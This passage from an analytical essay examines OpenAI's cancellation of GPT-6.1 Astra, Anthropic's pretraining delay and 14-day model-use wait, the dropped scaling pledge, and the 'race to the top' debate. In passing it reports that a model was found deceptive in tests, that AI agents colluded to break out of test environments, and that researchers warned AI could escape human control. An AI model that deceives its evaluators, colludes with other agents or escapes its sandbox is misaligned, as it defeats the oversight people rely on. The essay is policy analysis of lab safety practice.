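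OpenAI announced the decision as the company's own, and Jain explained it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees the result. If OpenAI followed that procedure, the final decision belonged to executives who are also responsible for growth. Beaumont reported that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Nobody has reported that an executive wanted to launch anyway, so the episode doesn't show whether safety staff could have stopped one who did.

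Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but argued that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection has force even if the decision was right, because OpenAI wrote the tests, set the standard and judged the result. It could have decided differently without outsiders learning that there was a decision to make.

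OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to six weeks after the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. A few weeks is a long time for a company that had released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. OpenAI still remained competitive, with Artificial Analysis ranking GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best evidence that OpenAI used the time well would be the new model's scores on the two evaluations that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

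### Employees' fears about unreleased models

Cancelling a launch protects customers, but many of the people who raised alarms in 2026 were worried about what happens inside the companies. Siddiqui described resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that AI agents had worked together to break out of their test environments. Researchers, including some at Anthropic, warned that the technology could soon escape human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Altman responded at a September staff meeting by raising the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, though agreement looked difficult.

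Outsiders can't easily check such warnings because the models and test results are confidential. The people giving the warnings may be wrong about the future, but they know more than anyone else about what the newest systems do. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. A release gate doesn't prevent this, because a model can do that work without being released.

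### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's measures dealt more directly with work inside the company. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic had decided that the next generation required better alignment and security than the company then had. It particularly wanted to better protect its model weights, which a thief could copy and run. Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

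Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). They set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaned training data and replaced outside software with their own. Amodei said the delay had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Only a manager shared by all the teams could make a transfer of staff like this, and it meant that no team had to volunteer to fall behind another.

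A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and been about to spend its compute on their later training anyway. The public can't rule this out, but the company's plans for November would settle the question. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, so METR would be well placed to ask for those plans.

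Amodei conceded that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think it will recover most of that time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives their model's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5–7% of its length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

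Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how much ground Anthropic stood to lose to competitors, while Lifland was estimating how much time the world would gain. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so the delay could seriously weaken Anthropic's position and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. It could affect safety more than timing if the model Anthropic trains in January is better protected and better behaved.

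### Fourteen days between models

The second measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. METR had reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The wait gives researchers time to study a model before it contributes to its successor.

Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributed the difference between that proposal and Anthropic's own wait to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen its wait over time.

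Lifland's group modelled both versions, on the assumption that the wait stays in force throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

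A two-week wait can therefore delay dangerous AI more than a six-week pause in pretraining. The wait keeps applying, so researchers always work with tools that are at least two weeks out of date, and their slower research also delays later improvements to those tools. Postponing a single training run has no such cumulative effect. But a company could undo much of the benefit by deciding that a new model was only a minor update. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and somebody would have to decide what counts as significant.

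Lifland welcomed the wait, but his group would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. The group expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

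### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, once included a pledge not to train a model unless the company could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. That pledge might have required a delay like the one in November, but Anthropic dropped it when it revised the policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that it would not help for Anthropic to stop on its own.

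Kaplan's argument is stronger for a long stop than for a short delay. If Anthropic left the race for two years, its competitors would carry on, and it would lose most of its influence over them. A short delay can produce better safeguards while the company keeps its position. Rivals also do not always cancel out what one company does. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the reduction in risk that a common rule would.

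The November decision partly contradicts Kaplan, since Anthropic held back alone because it thought its safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic also went further than its October share filing had suggested, at least as Mowshowitz interpreted it. But it chose to delay at a time when it thought a delay was manageable. The old pledge would have applied even when a competitor was about to overtake the company, which made the pledge valuable and presumably also made Anthropic uncomfortable with it. No test or safeguard went undone because Anthropic dropped the pledge, so dropping it was not itself a safety shortcut, though it did make a future shortcut harder to call a broken promise.

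### The "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company does more good in the race than outside it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". He says a company should show "by example that responsible practices are possible", then use "market-like forces" to make the rest of the industry adopt them. He adds that this doesn't mean hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. Other companies can copy Anthropic's published safety methods, and its analyses of risk help the public judge all developers.

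Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says the same sometimes happens with customers and the media.

He admits to "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

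Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the footnote weakened the case for leading, because if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier to do so. He also objected that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to better safety practices and one to superintelligence, and that its idea of "the top" is "woefully inadequate". In October, he had written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough.

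Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and resigned about two years later. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, accepts that the company's founders and staff sincerely want to do good. Zarkesh thinks this is part of the problem, because people who believe their company is the most responsible have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and that makes each compromise easier to justify.

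According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh cites the dropped pledge and Anthropic's reversal of a decision to end zero data retention as examples of safety policy giving way to competition. Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't keep a customer's data, which can make misuse harder to investigate.

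Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic has accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who have trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. The letter's most interesting claim is that Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because its case for staying ahead depends on their being less trustworthy. Its staff also have a reason, according to the letter, since a kinder view of OpenAI would force them to ask whether their own work had made things worse.

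One can put the dispute into a rough formula. Let a be the chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI first, and b the chance if a rival does. Let q be the chance that Anthropic is first, t the improvement that comes from rivals copying its safety practices, and d the harm from making everyone hurry. Anthropic's presence in the race helps if

q(a − b) + t > d.

Another LessWrong commenter, defending Amodei, imagined an 80% chance of a good outcome if Anthropic moves fast (a) and 60% if somebody else does (b). With a one-in-three chance of being first, the first term is worth 6.7 percentage points. If b were 75%, the term would be worth only 1.7 points, and a small amount of extra haste would outweigh it unless t were large. The result therefore depends heavily on b, which Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a motive to underestimate. Mowshowitz doubts a as well, since a company can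 be more careful than its rivals and still take too many risks.

Amodei's recruiting story suggests that t is above zero, but it doesn't show how large t is. Rivals may adopt a practice that takes little effort and attracts staff, such as publishing a report, and ignore one that delays them by months. When Amodei announced the six-week delay, no other company had matched it, although OpenAI had already held back training for its own reasons.

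Zarkesh gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for the delay, the embedded evaluators and the transfer of staff, and doesn't accuse the company of skipping a particular safety test. Jacob Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but feared that it would. An insider's fear isn't evidence that this has happened, but it is relevant to the February revision, because a company that may later be tempted to compromise safety has a greater need for a rule it can't easily drop.

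Trust between rivals may soon matter in practice. Zarkesh praises OpenAI for publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which laboratories usually guard closely. Companies could use these figures to agree on a pace of development. But loss only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is, and OpenAI may favour the measure because it suits its own position. Anthropic will be able to find reasonable arguments against this or any other scheme, and Zarkesh worries that it won't be able to distinguish those arguments from self-interest.

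### Scrutiny, shareholders and lawsuits

Both companies made their decisions under public scrutiny. OpenAI confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face break-in and one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Courts were already handling cases over harm that users blamed on ChatGPT. Releasing a model that OpenAI had found deceptive in its own tests would have been a serious legal risk, because a plaintiff could use the results as evidence that the company knew about the deception.

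Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, a match for GPT-6 Astra, two days after OpenAI gave up its next release, so a close rival does not always make a company launch. The case can't show what OpenAI would have done with the same test results without scrutiny.

The obvious pressure on Anthropic came from investors. It had listed on the Nasdaq earlier in November, and its shares had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before the announcement. On the morning of 30 November they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's price can have many causes, but there was clearly no mass sell-off. A reputation for care can be worth money to a company that sells to cautious businesses, and Amodei's theory relies on this.

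The delay can be sincere even if the company has a commercial motive, but that motive is most effective at making the company follow through on measures outsiders can see, such as a late release. Outsiders can't see whether an engineer used a new model on day 10 instead of day 14, so an evaluator with access to internal records is more necessary for checking the waiting period than the postponed training run.

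Amodei has promised to extend the training run's postponement if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. An extension would be harder on Anthropic than the first six weeks were, since its rivals will have had longer to catch up or pull ahead.
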